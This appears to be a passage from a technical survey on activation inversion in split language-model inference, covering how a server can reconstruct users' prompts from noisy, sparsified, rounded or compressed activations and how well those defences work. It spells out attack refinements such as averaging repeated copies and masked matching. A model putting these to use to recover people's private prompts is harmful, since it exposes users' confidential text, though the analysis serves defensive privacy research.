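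Activation matching lowers the reconstruction score here by 8 to 10 points at every noise level, although it raised the score from 89.3% to 95.8% on the same kind of text without noise. A search that closely fits the observed activations also fits their noise, which moves a good draft away from the true text. This is direct evidence that activation matching is not generally robust to noise.

It doesn't contradict Fan and Wang's results at low noise. In another test, Qin and colleagues added noise to the token embeddings instead of the activations. Matching raised the score from 86.0% to 91.1% at the lightest noise level but lowered it from 72.3% to 42.3% at the heaviest. A sensible attacker would therefore use matching when the noise is light and rely on trained networks when it is heavy.

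Two differences limit how far these results apply to split inference. An inference server never receives gradients, so it cannot run the strongest version of the attack. But it usually has the exact client weights, so it could train noise-aware experts on the same layers the client uses. No one has reported how well such experts would do against Qwen3-0.6B at noise 1, where ActInv recovers almost nothing.

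### What the server gains from repeated messages

So far, the server has received each activation once. Suppose it receives $n$ copies of the same activation, and the client has drawn fresh noise for each. The server can average them:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_j + \xi_j^{(i)}\big) = h_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_j^{(i)}.$$

The activation is the same in every copy, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The noise partly cancels. The variances of $n$ independent draws add up to $n\sigma^2$, and dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, which leaves

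$$\frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The standard deviation therefore shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. This is a derivation, and none of the attacks described above uses it.

In the three-word vocabulary from earlier, the client sends "dog", whose activation is (0, 0.5), and the noise (0.1, −0.6) makes the attacker choose "cat". Suppose the client sends three more copies, with noise of (−0.3, 0.2), (0.4, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1). The four noise vectors average only (0.025, −0.1), so the attacker gets (0.025, 0.4) by averaging the four noisy activations. Working back through the client layer gives (0.0125, 0.8), which is clearly nearest to "dog".

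For Qwen3-0.6B, averaging enough copies would reduce the noise level from 1 to 0.1, raising the expected precision from 3.6% to 94.5%. The attacker needs 100 copies if Fan and Wang's noise levels are standard deviations, or ten if they are variances.

The client's design determines whether a server gets that many copies. A simple client reruns the whole text through its layers for each new token of the answer and sends all the resulting activations again. Later tokens don't affect earlier activations, so the rows for "Did the doctor double my dose" are the same each time, apart from the fresh noise. A 100-token answer would give the server about 100 copies of the prompt. A more efficient client sends each row only once per answer, because the server stores what it needs from earlier rows.

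Even then, copies can build up over several requests. A user may ask for a second answer to the same question, a chat program may resend the whole conversation with each new message, or a company's program may start every request with the same confidential instructions. Two requests produce identical activations only up to the point where their text first differs, so the server can average only the shared opening.

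The client can prevent averaging by storing its noisy activations and resending them when the text repeats. It can also derive the noise from the text and a secret key, so that the same text always gets the same noise. Either way, the server can tell that the text is a repeat but gets no second sample to average. Rounding also prevents averaging, since it makes the same error each time the text is sent.

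### What a formal guarantee would cost

Tests against known attacks can't rule out a better one. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that holds against every attack, whatever the attacker knows and however much computing power they have. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring inputs $x$ and $x'$ and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

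$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(x') \in S] + \delta.$$

In most applications of differential privacy, the inputs are databases, and two databases are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. In split inference, the client hides its own text from the server, so any two texts are neighbours. This version is called local differential privacy.

A small $\varepsilon$ means that the noisy activations the server receives would have been almost equally likely if the client had sent a different text. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, leaving aside the small allowance $\delta$. Suppose whoever runs the server knows every word in the prompt except the fourth, and considers "double" and "halve" equally likely. After seeing the noisy activations, they can be at most about 62% sure of either.

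The Gaussian mechanism achieves this by adding normally distributed noise. The amount depends on the sensitivity $\Delta$, which is the greatest possible distance between the clean outputs for two inputs. Activations have no fixed maximum length, so the client first clips them. If a vector is longer than 1, the client scales it down to length 1. Two such vectors can be at most 2 apart, when they point in opposite directions. The classical formula, which applies when $\varepsilon$ is below 1, then asks for

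$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta \sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $\Delta = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the result is

$$\sigma = \frac{2 \times 4.845}{0.5} \approx 19.4.$$

The client must add noise with a standard deviation of about 19.4 to every coordinate of a vector whose length is at most 1. In GPT-2, with 768 coordinates, the noise vector is about 540 times as long as the activation. The cosine similarity between the clean and noisy vectors is then about 0.002, so the server receives practically no usable information about the activation.

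The classical formula gives somewhat more noise than necessary. An exact calculation for the same guarantee gives a standard deviation of about 14, but the difference doesn't matter in practice here. The formula above protects only one activation, and a prompt has one for each token. If the client clips each row to length 1, two six-token prompts can differ by $2\sqrt{6}$ in total, and the classical formula gives a standard deviation of about 47. Protecting only the word "double" still takes more noise than protecting one activation, because that word also affects the activations of "my" and "dose".

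If the client sends the same activation $n$ times with independent noise, an attacker can average the copies, so the client has to multiply the noise's standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$ to keep the same guarantee. For 100 copies, the standard deviation rises from 19.4 to 194.

Differential privacy reduces accuracy far less when an organisation publishes statistics about many people. If a million people contribute to an average, each of them changes it very little, so a little noise hides any one person's contribution. But a split model needs the details of one person's message to answer it, and the noise has to hide those same details.

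The experiments so far don't come close to such a guarantee. Neither Fan and Wang nor Qu and colleagues describe clipping before they add noise, so their noise levels don't correspond to any value of $\varepsilon$. Qin and colleagues do clip, but their privacy parameter is $\varepsilon$ divided by the clipping threshold of 2,000, so the table's values of 7.0 and 4.0 correspond to $\varepsilon = 14{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 8{,}000$. At $\varepsilon = 8{,}000$, the two probabilities may differ by a factor of $e^{8000}$, a number with 3,475 digits. That makes the guarantee meaningless, even though this much noise raised the model's perplexity to 269. Such noise can still hinder a particular attack, as the falling scores show, but differential privacy gives the client no reason to trust it.

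### Repairing the answer on the client

If noise strong enough to protect the text degrades the server's output, the client might be able to repair that output, as Mai, Yan and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Split-and-Denoise*. Their client runs only the embedding layer, adds noise to the token embeddings and sends them to the server. The server runs the rest of the model and returns its output vectors. A small denoising model on the user's device then estimates what the server would have returned without the noise.

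Unlike the server, the client knows the original text and the exact noise it added, so its denoising model can use both. Denoising the result afterward doesn't weaken the protection, because the server receives the same noisy embeddings either way.

*Split-and-Denoise* also relaxes the guarantee. In the variant of differential privacy that it uses, the allowed ratio between two probabilities grows with the distance between the two inputs:

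$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\eta\, \mathrm{dist}(x, x')} \Pr[M(x') \in S].$$

The parameter $\eta$ sets how quickly the protection weakens as the distance between embeddings grows. It is harder for the server to distinguish "doctor" from "surgeon", whose embedding is close by, than from "banana". Protecting words this way takes less noise than hiding every difference equally well. But hiding which of two similar words the user wrote may not be enough for a medical question if both reveal the subject.

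In later work, the server also returns activations from its intermediate layers, which help the client correct the error progressively instead of inferring everything from the final output.

*Split-and-Denoise* produces vectors for tasks such as text classification, where the client needs one good output per text. Generating an answer is harder because the client would have to use its denoised vectors to choose each token, which the server does in ordinary split inference. Each wrong token would then become part of the input for the next step.

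A denoising model also can't restore information that the server's output no longer contains. It can correct a moderate error, but it can't redo the server's computation because it doesn't have the server's blocks. When the server responds to a question about horror movies with remarks on investments, there may be nothing left to repair. Denoising is more useful at noise levels where the answer is damaged but still on topic. For Qwen3-0.6B, those levels would lie between 0.1 and 1, where Fan and Wang measured neither recovery nor utility.

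## How much text survives when most activation entries are set to zero?

In activation sparsification, the client sets most entries of an activation to zero and leaves only those of largest magnitude unchanged. The hope is that the server's blocks rely mainly on the large entries, while an attacker needs the small ones to tell similar tokens apart. This adds negligible work for the client. Fan and Wang measured 1.00 seconds per thousand tokens for everything the client does, about the same as with noise. Sparsification can also reduce traffic, because the client only has to send the remaining values and their positions.

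### Which entries the client removes

Suppose an activation has ten entries:

$$h = (3,\ -0.2,\ 0.5,\ -2,\ 0.1,\ 1,\ -0.4,\ 0.3,\ 1.6,\ -0.6).$$

At a ratio of 0.5, the client replaces the five entries closest to zero and sends

$$\tilde{h} = (3,\ 0,\ 0,\ -2,\ 0,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 1.6,\ -0.6).$$

Sparsification ranks entries by magnitude, ignoring sign, so it sets 0.5 to zero before −2. At a ratio of 0.7, the entries 3, −2 and 1.6 remain, and at 0.9 only 3 remains.

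Because the surviving entries keep their values, the cosine similarity between the original and the sparsified activation is the ratio of their lengths, $\lVert \tilde{h} \rVert / \lVert h \rVert$. For this activation it is 0.98 at a sparsification ratio of 0.5, 0.94 at 0.7 and 0.72 at 0.9. Deleting half of the entries barely changes the vector's direction because the deleted entries are the smallest ones. If the entries followed a normal distribution, the smallest 50% would hold only 7% of the squared length, the smallest 70% would hold 22%, and the smallest 90% would hold 56%. We should therefore expect little protection at 0.5 and much more at 0.9.

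The benchmark *VFLAIR-LLM* (2025), which collects attacks and defences for split language models, also defines sparsification as dropping the elements close to zero and the rate as the share dropped. But the "sparsify-10%" defence in *LLM-Attack Suite* keeps a tenth of the entries, so it corresponds to a ratio of 0.9.

Fan and Wang test element-level and token-level sparsification but don't define the token-level version. It probably ranks the entries within each token's row, so that every token loses the same share, while the element-level version probably ranks all the entries of the prompt together. Token-level sparsification is unlikely to mean deleting whole rows, because the attacker still gets 73% precision on Qwen3-0.6B and 90% on Falcon3-1B at a ratio of 0.7. If whole rows were deleted, the server would receive nothing for most tokens at that ratio, and the attacker would have to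 infer them from faint traces in the rows of later ones.

The two versions protect about equally well. At 0.5 and 0.7 on Qwen3-0.6B, the element-level version lowers precision by about three points more. At 0.9, the token-level version protects slightly better on that model but seven points worse on Falcon3-1B. Fan and Wang use the element-level version in their other tests, and the numbers below are for that version.

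### What the attacker still recovers

The table gives ActInv's results on the general questions of AlpacaEval, with five blocks on the client.

| Share of entries set to zero | Qwen3-0.6B precision (%) | Qwen3-0.6B recall (%) | Falcon3-1B precision (%) | Falcon3-1B recall (%) | Qwen3-30B precision (%) | Qwen3-30B recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.83 | 98.54 | 95.69 | 92.25 | 99.95 | 99.49 |
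| 0.1 | 99.68 | 98.38 | 95.63 | 92.78 | 99.95 | 98.99 |
| 0.3 | 99.38 | 97.41 | 95.42 | 92.46 | 99.11 | 98.35 |
| 0.5 | 92.92 | 85.53 | 94.26 | 91.02 | 97.38 | 95.85 |
| 0.7 | 69.63 | 61.05 | 88.38 | 81.62 | 82.90 | 76.28 |
| 0.9 | 27.80 | 22.57 | 34.41 | 25.53 | 45.83 | 37.23 |

When the client removes up to 30% of the activation entries, the losses in precision and recall are negligible in all three models. At 50%, they are still small for Falcon3-1B and Qwen3-30B, but Qwen3-0.6B loses 13 points of recall. At 70%, Falcon3-1B loses 7 points of precision and 11 of recall, Qwen3-30B loses 17 and 23, and Qwen3-0.6B loses 30 and 37. Fan and Wang write that precision and recall "decrease only modestly" even at 70%, which is a fair description only of Falcon3-1B.

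iCliniq's medical questions are harder to protect. At a sparsity of 0.7, precision is 84% for Qwen3-0.6B, 93% for Falcon3-1B and 89% for Qwen3-30B. Even at 0.9, it is still between 41% and 54%. Fan and Wang suggest that medical terms are easier to recover because their embeddings lie far from those of other words. The questions are also three times as long, which gives the search more context for each token. Nobody has separated the effects of vocabulary and length.

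The larger Qwen model leaks more than the smaller one at every ratio from 0.5 upwards, possibly because larger models usually have longer activation vectors, so the same ratio leaves more numbers for the attacker to match.

A reconstruction with 70% precision can still reveal what the input said. For the question about horror movies and roller coasters, Fan and Wang's printed reconstruction at a ratio of 0.7 has some stray fragments and ends with "vascular" instead of "experiences", but the question is still clear. At 0.9, most of the text is gibberish in several languages, yet "scared", "watching" and "roller coast" survive. A reader could guess the subject from these words, but the model, working from the same sparsified activations, answered off topic, with remarks about visiting a significant place and the role of chance.

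At a sparsification ratio of 0.9, Qwen3-30B has a ROUGE-L of 0.65 but a recall of only 37%. A common subsequence can't contain more tokens than the two texts share, so either the two scores are computed over different units or one of them is wrong. Precision and recall at least fall steadily as the ratio rises.

### What the answers lose

GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 4 on five criteria, as it did for noise. For Qwen3-30B, Fan and Wang report only accuracy and completeness, so the table includes the mean of these two grades for every model.

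| Share of entries set to zero | Qwen3-0.6B, all five grades | Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy and completeness | Falcon3-1B, all five grades | Falcon3-1B, accuracy and completeness | Qwen3-30B, accuracy and completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.13 | 2.11 | 2.30 | 2.01 | 3.51 |
| 0.3 | 2.77 | 1.57 | 1.70 | 1.46 | 2.73 |
| 0.5 | 2.36 | 1.59 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 1.95 |
| 0.7 | 1.84 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 1.78 |
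| 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 1.47 |

Removing a tenth of the entries lowers the five-grade average only a little compared with the lightest noise, which gave averages of 3.16 for Qwen3-0.6B and 2.47 for Falcon3-1B.

Setting half of the activation entries to zero is a very poor defense because, in all three models, the answers deteriorate well before the attacker's reconstruction does. On Falcon3-1B, the average grade falls to 0.89, while the attacker loses less than two points of precision. On Qwen3-30B, accuracy and completeness fall by 44% between ratios of 0.1 and 0.5, while the attacker's precision falls by less than three points.

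The average of the five grades understates how much sparsification harms the answers. At a sparsification level of 0.9, Qwen3-0.6B still averages 1.62 because clarity and style both score above 3.4, but it scores only 0.07 for accuracy and 0.13 for completeness. Its answers are fluent and well organised but almost always wrong, so judging the defence by how they read would miss the damage.

Noise looks like the better of the two defences on these figures. For Qwen3-0.6B, noise of 0.1 and a sparsification ratio of 0.5 leave the attacker with nearly the same scores, about 94% precision and 86% recall, but the answers get an average grade of 2.64 with noise and 2.36 with sparsification. At the strongest setting of each, the content of the answers is equally useless, with accuracy grades of 0.05 and 0.07, but noise cuts the attacker's precision to 4% and sparsification only to 28%. The ranking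 is the same for Falcon3-1B. Noise of 1 and a ratio of 0.7 both ruin the answers, but the attacker keeps 79% precision against noise and 88% against sparsification.

These results concern sparsification by magnitude. PriPert also sets entries to zero, but it chooses them by their effect on the reconstruction.

### Other attacks on sparsified activations

Fan and Wang also ran three earlier attacks on Qwen3-8B with half of the entries set to zero. The scores are means of precision and recall on AlpacaEval.

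| Attack | No defence (%) | Half of the entries set to zero (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 43.08 | 18.57 | 24.51 |
| TBS | 88.32 | 81.97 | 6.35 |
| Penalty and candidate checking | 98.48 | 95.57 | 2.91 |
| ActInv | 99.52 | 96.61 | 2.91 |

The three attacks that search for matching embeddings lose little, while the classifier of Luo and colleagues loses more than half of its already low score. A classifier trained only on complete activations will do badly when half of the entries are set to zero, but the attacker can easily zero entries in the training examples in the same way. Fan and Wang don't say whether they did this. Training on noisy examples helped greatly against noise, so the classifier's 18.57% is probably due more to the attacker's preparation than to the defence.

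ActInv's reported score of 96.61% for Qwen3-8B also needs checking, because it matches the mean of the precision and recall for Qwen3-30B at this ratio (97.38% and 95.85%, with a mean of 96.615%). In the comparison under noise, ActInv's score for Qwen3-8B also matched a result for another model. One match could easily be chance, but two in the same small comparison suggest that some scores may come from other experiments. If so, ActInv's one-point lead over the attack with candidate checking comes from comparing results on two different models.

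In an independent test of extreme sparsification, Politis and Pappas (*LLM-Attack Suite*) trained GPT-2, split after its sixth layer, with the client sending only the largest tenth of each activation's entries. Their attacker used only the linear map from activations to token embeddings, without checking candidates. This simple attack scored about 60 points above a trivial guess without a defence, and about 24 with nine tenths of the entries missing. Recovery rose during training, from 17.5% in the first eight steps to 25.9% in the second half of a 100-step run.

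The similarity to ActInv's 28% on Qwen3-0.6B may be a coincidence, because the model, attack and texts all differ from Fan and Wang's. But in both studies, a tenth of the entries is enough to recover roughly a quarter of the tokens, even with an attack that doesn't account for the missing entries.

### Does cosine distance ignore the missing entries?

Real activations almost never contain an exact zero, so an attacker who knows about the defence can recognise the zeroed entries and leave them out of the comparison. Fan and Wang argue that ActInv already leaves them out, because cosine distance is "inherently insensitive to zero-valued dimensions". They give this as a reason for choosing cosine over Euclidean distance.

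The argument is only partly right, because cosine similarity also divides by the guess's length. A zero in the received activation removes that position from the dot product, but the guess's entry there still adds to that length. A guess with the correct value in that position therefore scores worse than one with a zero.

For example, suppose that the true activation is (3, 4, 1) and the server receives (3, 4, 0). Their cosine similarity is

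$$\frac{3 \times 3 + 4 \times 4 + 1 \times 0}{\sqrt{26} \times \sqrt{25}} = \frac{25}{25.5} \approx 0.98.$$

Any input that produces (3, 4, 0) has a similarity of 1 to the received activation, so it matches better than the true input. A wrong token that produces (3, 3.5, 0) would have a similarity of 0.998, and an attacker who compares all three entries would prefer it to the right token.

Comparing only the entries that the client sent corrects this. If $S$ is the set of their positions, the masked distance between a guess's activation $g$ and the received activation $\tilde{h}$ is

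$$1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in S} g_i \tilde{h}_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S} g_i^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i \in S} \tilde{h}_i^2}} .$$

For the true token, this compares (3, 4) with (3, 4), so the similarity is 1. The wrong token's similarity is still 0.998, so the true token now scores higher. Fan and Wang report no such masked attack, so their tables show how sparsification performs only against an attacker who treats the missing entries as real zeros.

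Masking would not necessarily improve ActInv at every ratio. In GPT-2, a ratio of 0.9 leaves 77 of the 768 entries. The attack still adjusts 768 numbers per token, so many guesses would match the 77 values perfectly, and most of them would lie far from any real token. Every deleted entry was small, so the zeros in the unmasked comparison are close to the original values, and masking discards that information.

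The attacker can use this information without assuming that the deleted entries were zero. If the client ranks each row separately, every deleted entry was no larger in magnitude than the smallest one sent in that row. In the ten-entry example, the sent entry with the smallest magnitude is −0.6, so each deleted entry must lie between −0.6 and 0.6. The attacker can compare a guess with the exact values of the sent entries, and penalise the guess's other entries only if they fall outside this range.

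Testing candidate tokens makes better use of the mask than adjusting embeddings does. Sparsification contains no randomness, so if the attacker has the exact client weights and has already recovered "Did the doctor", running "Did the doctor double" through the client layers reproduces the client's numbers, apart from rounding. The sent entries of the fourth activation therefore match, whether the ratio is 0.5 or 0.9. A wrong token would cause a mistake only if it also matched every sent entry. The injectivity theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to complete activations, but an accidental match on the 77 entries sent at a ratio of 0.9 is very unlikely among 50,257 tokens.

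This conclusion comes from reasoning, not measurement. An attacker without the exact weights would get no exact matches, and testing the whole vocabulary at every position is slow, as SipIt's running times show. But the argument implies that the drop to 28% precision at a ratio of 0.9 reflects the limits of one search method. The quality of the answers drops regardless of which attack is used.

### Rounding the entries instead

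A client can also send less data by keeping every entry but storing each with fewer bits. Collaborative inference systems already use this quantisation to reduce traffic, and Qu and colleagues tested whether it also protects the prompt.

In a simple version with 4 bits, the client divides the largest magnitude in the activation by 7 and rounds every entry to the nearest multiple of the result. For the ten-entry activation above, the step is 3/7, or about 0.43, and the server receives

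$$(3,\ 0,\ 0.43,\ -2.14,\ 0,\ 0.86,\ -0.43,\ 0.43,\ 1.71,\ -0.43).$$

The rounding errors together are about 9% as long as the activation. Zeroing half of the entries caused an error twice that size.

Rounding does far more damage when one entry is much larger than the others, which often happens in large language models. If the first entry were 100 instead of 3, the 4-bit step would be about 14, and the other nine entries would all round to zero. With 8 bits, the step would be about 0.8, and the larger of those nine entries would keep approximate values.

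On Llama-65B, only 4-bit rounding prevented most of the recovery, cutting it to 29%, but it also badly damaged the answers. Qu and colleagues conclude that quantisation isn't an effective defence. They point out that developers who compress a model's weights can usually fine-tune it afterwards to make up for the errors, but a participant in collaborative inference can't because other people control the other weights. The errors also build up as activations pass from one participant to the next, so the last participant in a chain of four receives activations that three others have rounded in turn.

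Rounding is as predictable as sparsification, so the same objection applies. An attacker who knows the rounding rule can round each candidate's activations the same way, at the same points in the chain, before comparing them. Gradient search can't work through the rounding, because a small change in an entry usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, but testing candidates doesn't require gradients. Qu and colleagues don't describe doing this in their test, so the 29% may underestimate what an attacker could recover from 4-bit activations.

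Rounding and sparsification both still send far more than the 16 bits that are enough to identify a token. A GPT-2 activation has 768 entries. Rounding each entry to 4 bits leaves 3,072 bits, and keeping 77 entries at 16-bit precision leaves 1,232 bits for the values alone.

### Compressing the activation

Sparsification and rounding treat the entries one at a time, while a compressor replaces the whole activation with a shorter list of numbers, each of which combines many entries. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas tested two compressors on GPT-2, which reduced each activation from 768 numbers to 64, 128 or 256.

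The simpler one uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations of some sample text vary most. The client sends only the activation's coordinates along the first 64, 128 or 256 of these directions. The other, a trained bottleneck, starts from the same directions and adds a small learned correction. This correction is trained to make the tokens harder to recover with probes, which are small networks that predict the tokens from the compressed message.

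The attacker knows the compressor and includes it in the search. If $K$ is the compressor and $c$ is the message that the server receives, the attack looks for

$$\arg\min_{\hat{H}_0}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(K(F_C(\hat{H}_0)),\ c\big)$$

and then picks the nearest token at each position. This is activation matching with one more layer to invert. The attacker doesn't try to restore the missing numbers, and instead compresses each guess just as the client compressed the true activation.

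With either compressor fixed in advance, this attack recovered between 18.85% and 68.59% of the tokens on average, depending on where Politis and Pappas split GPT-2. Recovery was lowest when they split it after the eleventh of its twelve layers and highest when they split it after the second. Each percentage is an average over three training runs and all three message lengths, so we can't tell from it how many more tokens the attack recovers from 256 numbers than from 64.

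Training the bottleneck to defeat probes didn't help against this attack. At nine of the eleven split points, the attacker recovered slightly more from the trained bottleneck than from plain principal components, and the two never differed by more than 1.8 points. A compressor can make it hard for a probe to read the token directly from the message without affecting the attack, which only needs the right text to reproduce the message.

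Politis and Pappas also trained the bottleneck together with the client's layers and gave the attacker the final versions of both. Recovery ranged from 23.52% to 67.68%, so training them together brought no clear benefit either.

These figures are probably closer to a minimum than a maximum. The search ran for only 128 steps, compared with ActInv's 2,000, and did not check candidates against the received message. An attacker could run many more steps, since the 198 runs with fixed compressors took about 20 minutes in total, or six seconds for each set of 32 passages.

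A compressor can look much safer when the attacker doesn't know about it. Politis and Pappas also tested a fixed random map that reduces each activation to 64 numbers, using the simple linear attack, which makes no allowance for the map. After 500 training steps, the attack recovered less than 1% of the tokens, compared with 81% without a defence. But the map also prevented the model from learning much. Its training loss stayed between 7.42 and 7.75 (a perplexity of roughly 1,700 to 2,300), while the undefended model reached about 4.4 (a perplexity of about 80).

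## Why does a disturbed activation still reveal the right token?

When the client adds noise of 0.1 to the activations of Qwen3-0.6B, ActInv can no longer recover the exact token embeddings, but about 94% of the tokens it outputs are still correct. The client layers determine how large an error the noise causes in each guessed embedding. ActInv then picks the token whose embedding is nearest to the guess, which is the right token if the error is small enough.

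### From a disturbed activation to a wrong embedding

A smooth curve looks like a straight line from close up. In the same way, a smooth function of many numbers behaves like multiplication by a matrix when its input changes only slightly. That matrix is the Jacobian, $J$, which contains the derivative of every output number with respect to every input number. If $z$ is the prompt's true token embeddings, written as one long row, and $\Delta z$ is a small change to them, then

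$$F_C(z + \Delta z) \approx F_C(z) + \Delta z\, J.$$

For the six-token prompt in GPT-2, $J$ has 4,608 rows and 4,608 columns.

Suppose the client adds a disturbance $\delta$ to the activations. An attacker who matches the received activations as closely as possible ends up at $z + \Delta z$, where $\Delta z\, J \approx \delta$. The size of $\Delta z$ depends on the direction of $\delta$. Every matrix has pairs of directions, $p_i$ at the input and $q_i$ at the output, such that a step of length 1 along $p_i$ produces a step of length $s_i$ along $q_i$. The number $s_i$ is a singular value. The attacker works backwards, so a disturbance along $q_i$ becomes an input error divided by $s_i$:

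$$\lVert \Delta z \rVert^2 = \sum_i \frac{(\delta \cdot q_i)^2}{s_i^2}.$$

In the three-word vocabulary of "cat" (1, 0), "dog" (0, 1) and "car" (−1, 0), the client layer doubles the first number and halves the second, so its singular values are 2 and 0.5. The client sends the activation for "dog", which is (0, 0.5).

| Disturbance | Received activation | Estimated embedding | Nearest word |
|---|---|---|---|
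| (0, −0.3) | (0, 0.2) | (0, 0.4) | dog |
| (0, −0.55) | (0, −0.05) | (0, −0.1) | cat and car, tied |
| (−0.55, 0) | (−0.55, 0.5) | (−0.275, 1) | dog |

The layer halves values along the weak axis, so a disturbance of −0.55 there moves the estimate by 1.1, and the attacker no longer recovers "dog". The same disturbance on the strong axis moves the estimate by only 0.275. The client would need a disturbance of more than 2 on that axis to hide the word.

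Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions*, worked out this analysis for a related attack, which reconstructs training images from gradients. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta z \rVert^2 \approx \sigma^2 \sum_i \frac{1}{s_i^2}.$$

In the example, this comes to $4.25\,\sigma^2$, of which the weak axis contributes $4\,\sigma^2$. A few weak directions can therefore cause nearly all of the error. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a disturbance protects best when it lies along directions with small singular values. They also note that the Jacobian changes with the input, so equal noise protects some inputs better than others.

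The derivation assumes a small disturbance, no singular value of zero, and an attacker who always finds the best match. A simplified lower bound based on the formula came close to the measured reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits.

The formula also assumes that the attacker matches activations by Euclidean distance, but ActInv uses cosine distance, which ignores any part of the disturbance that only changes an activation's length. In the first row of the table, the disturbance shortens the activation from 0.5 to 0.2, so it would not affect ActInv's matching. With real noise, the choice of distance hardly matters, because almost none of the noise lies along the activation.

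### Rounding removes small errors

Suppose the true embedding is $e$ and the closest other embedding is a distance $g$ away. If the estimate is less than $g/2$ from $e$, it must be more than $g/2$ from every other embedding, so rounding returns the right token. In the example, "dog" is 1.41 from both "cat" and "car", so rounding still returns "dog" for any error shorter than 0.71.

A longer error can still be harmless. An error of −0.9 on the weak axis moves the estimate to (0, 0.1), which is still nearest to "dog" because it has moved towards the midpoint between the other two words, not straight towards either. Rounding picks a wrong token $e'$ over the right token $e$ only if the part of the error that points from $e$ to $e'$ is longer than half the distance between them.

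Rounding therefore tolerates much larger errors in a real model than in two dimensions. A random error of length $\ell$ in 768 dimensions typically extends only about $\ell/28$ towards any one other token. GPT-2 has 50,256 other tokens, and the error will extend further towards some of them. Even if all of them were as close as the nearest one and lay in unrelated directions, the furthest it extended towards any of them would usually be a little over four times the typical distance. Rounding would then begin to fail only when the error was about six times as long as $g/2$.

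That estimate assumes the error is spread evenly over all directions. But dividing by the singular values concentrates the error in the directions where those values are small. If similar tokens also differ mainly in those directions, rounding will fail at a smaller error than estimated.

### How much room there is between tokens

The gap to the nearest neighbour differs from token to token. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* attributes its attack's failures on GPT-2 to narrow gaps. Very common words lie in a crowded region of the embedding table, where many rows point in nearly the same direction, so a small remaining mismatch can make the attack choose a neighbour instead. The most frequent errors were "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Names, technical terms and digits have more space around them.

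Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* reports that 417 of the 542 errors were on tokens that begin with a space, but most GPT-2 tokens in English prose do. Raw error counts are also biased towards common words because they don't account for how often each word occurs. The finding that the attack almost never missed content words is more persuasive.

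Tiny mismatches can't be the whole explanation either. The attack tests the 2,000 tokens nearest to its guess rather than only the closest one, so it should still find the right token when the guess is slightly off. With that setting and 1,000 search steps per token, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. Doubling the steps raised the figure to about 84%, and also testing 10,000 candidates raised it to 97.5%. In some prompts, thousands of wrong tokens must therefore have been closer to the guess than the right one, even with undisturbed activations. The attack inverted all twelve blocks of GPT-2 in these tests, which is harder than inverting the first five blocks of a larger model.

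An attacker who compares the activations of candidate tokens relies on a different gap, the distance between those activations. SipIt tolerates any disturbance smaller than half the smallest such gap, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved to be greater than zero for almost all weights. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) proved that half the gap is also the exact limit for keeping every prompt's activation distinct. Above that limit, some disturbance can always give two prompts the same activation by moving the closest pair to the midpoint between them.

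When the client rounds activations to multiples of a fixed step, von Strauss shows that two prompts' activations can't round to the same values if the step is smaller than the distance between them divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in each activation. This condition is sufficient but very cautious. The closest pair that Nikolaou and colleagues found after the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart, so with 4,096 values per activation, meeting the condition would require a step below 0.000016.

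In practice, almost all prompts still had distinct activations after much coarser rounding. Von Strauss computed the last token's activation for 100,000 texts from film reviews and web pages, at each layer of several Llama-3 and Qwen models. No two texts had identical activations at full precision or at 8 bits. At 4 bits, a few pairs became identical, mostly in deeper layers.

He also measured how far the activation moves per differing token between two prompts, focusing on the pairs where it moves least. This distance is a counterpart to the smallest singular value, but it covers differences between whole texts rather than tiny changes. It shrank as prompts got longer and as rounding got coarser. These measurements probably overstate the separation an attacker can rely on, since two sampled texts usually differ in many words, while an attacker has to tell apart prompts that differ in only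 one.

### Why limits on reconstruction error don't protect text

The same singular values appear in mathematical limits on what any attacker can achieve. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (2023) gave a lower limit on the reconstruction error of an arbitrary attack. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, tightened it. If the attacker knows nothing about the input beforehand and the Jacobian is the same everywhere, the two limits on the mean squared error per input number are

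$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{\sum_i s_i^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{d} \sum_i \frac{1}{s_i^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of input numbers. For the three-word example the older limit is $0.47\,\sigma^2$ and the newer one $2.13\,\sigma^2$. The older formula adds up the squared singular values before inverting, so the strong axis hides the weak one. The newer formula inverts each of them first, and it agrees with the error that Zhang and colleagues calculated, since $2.13\,\sigma^2$ is half of $4.25\,\sigma^2$, averaged over two numbers.

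A limit that holds for every attacker doesn't carry over to text. The proofs require inputs that vary continuously, and token embeddings don't, because there are only as many of them as there are tokens in the vocabulary. Hwang and colleagues tested their limit on images, adding a little noise to meet the continuity requirement.

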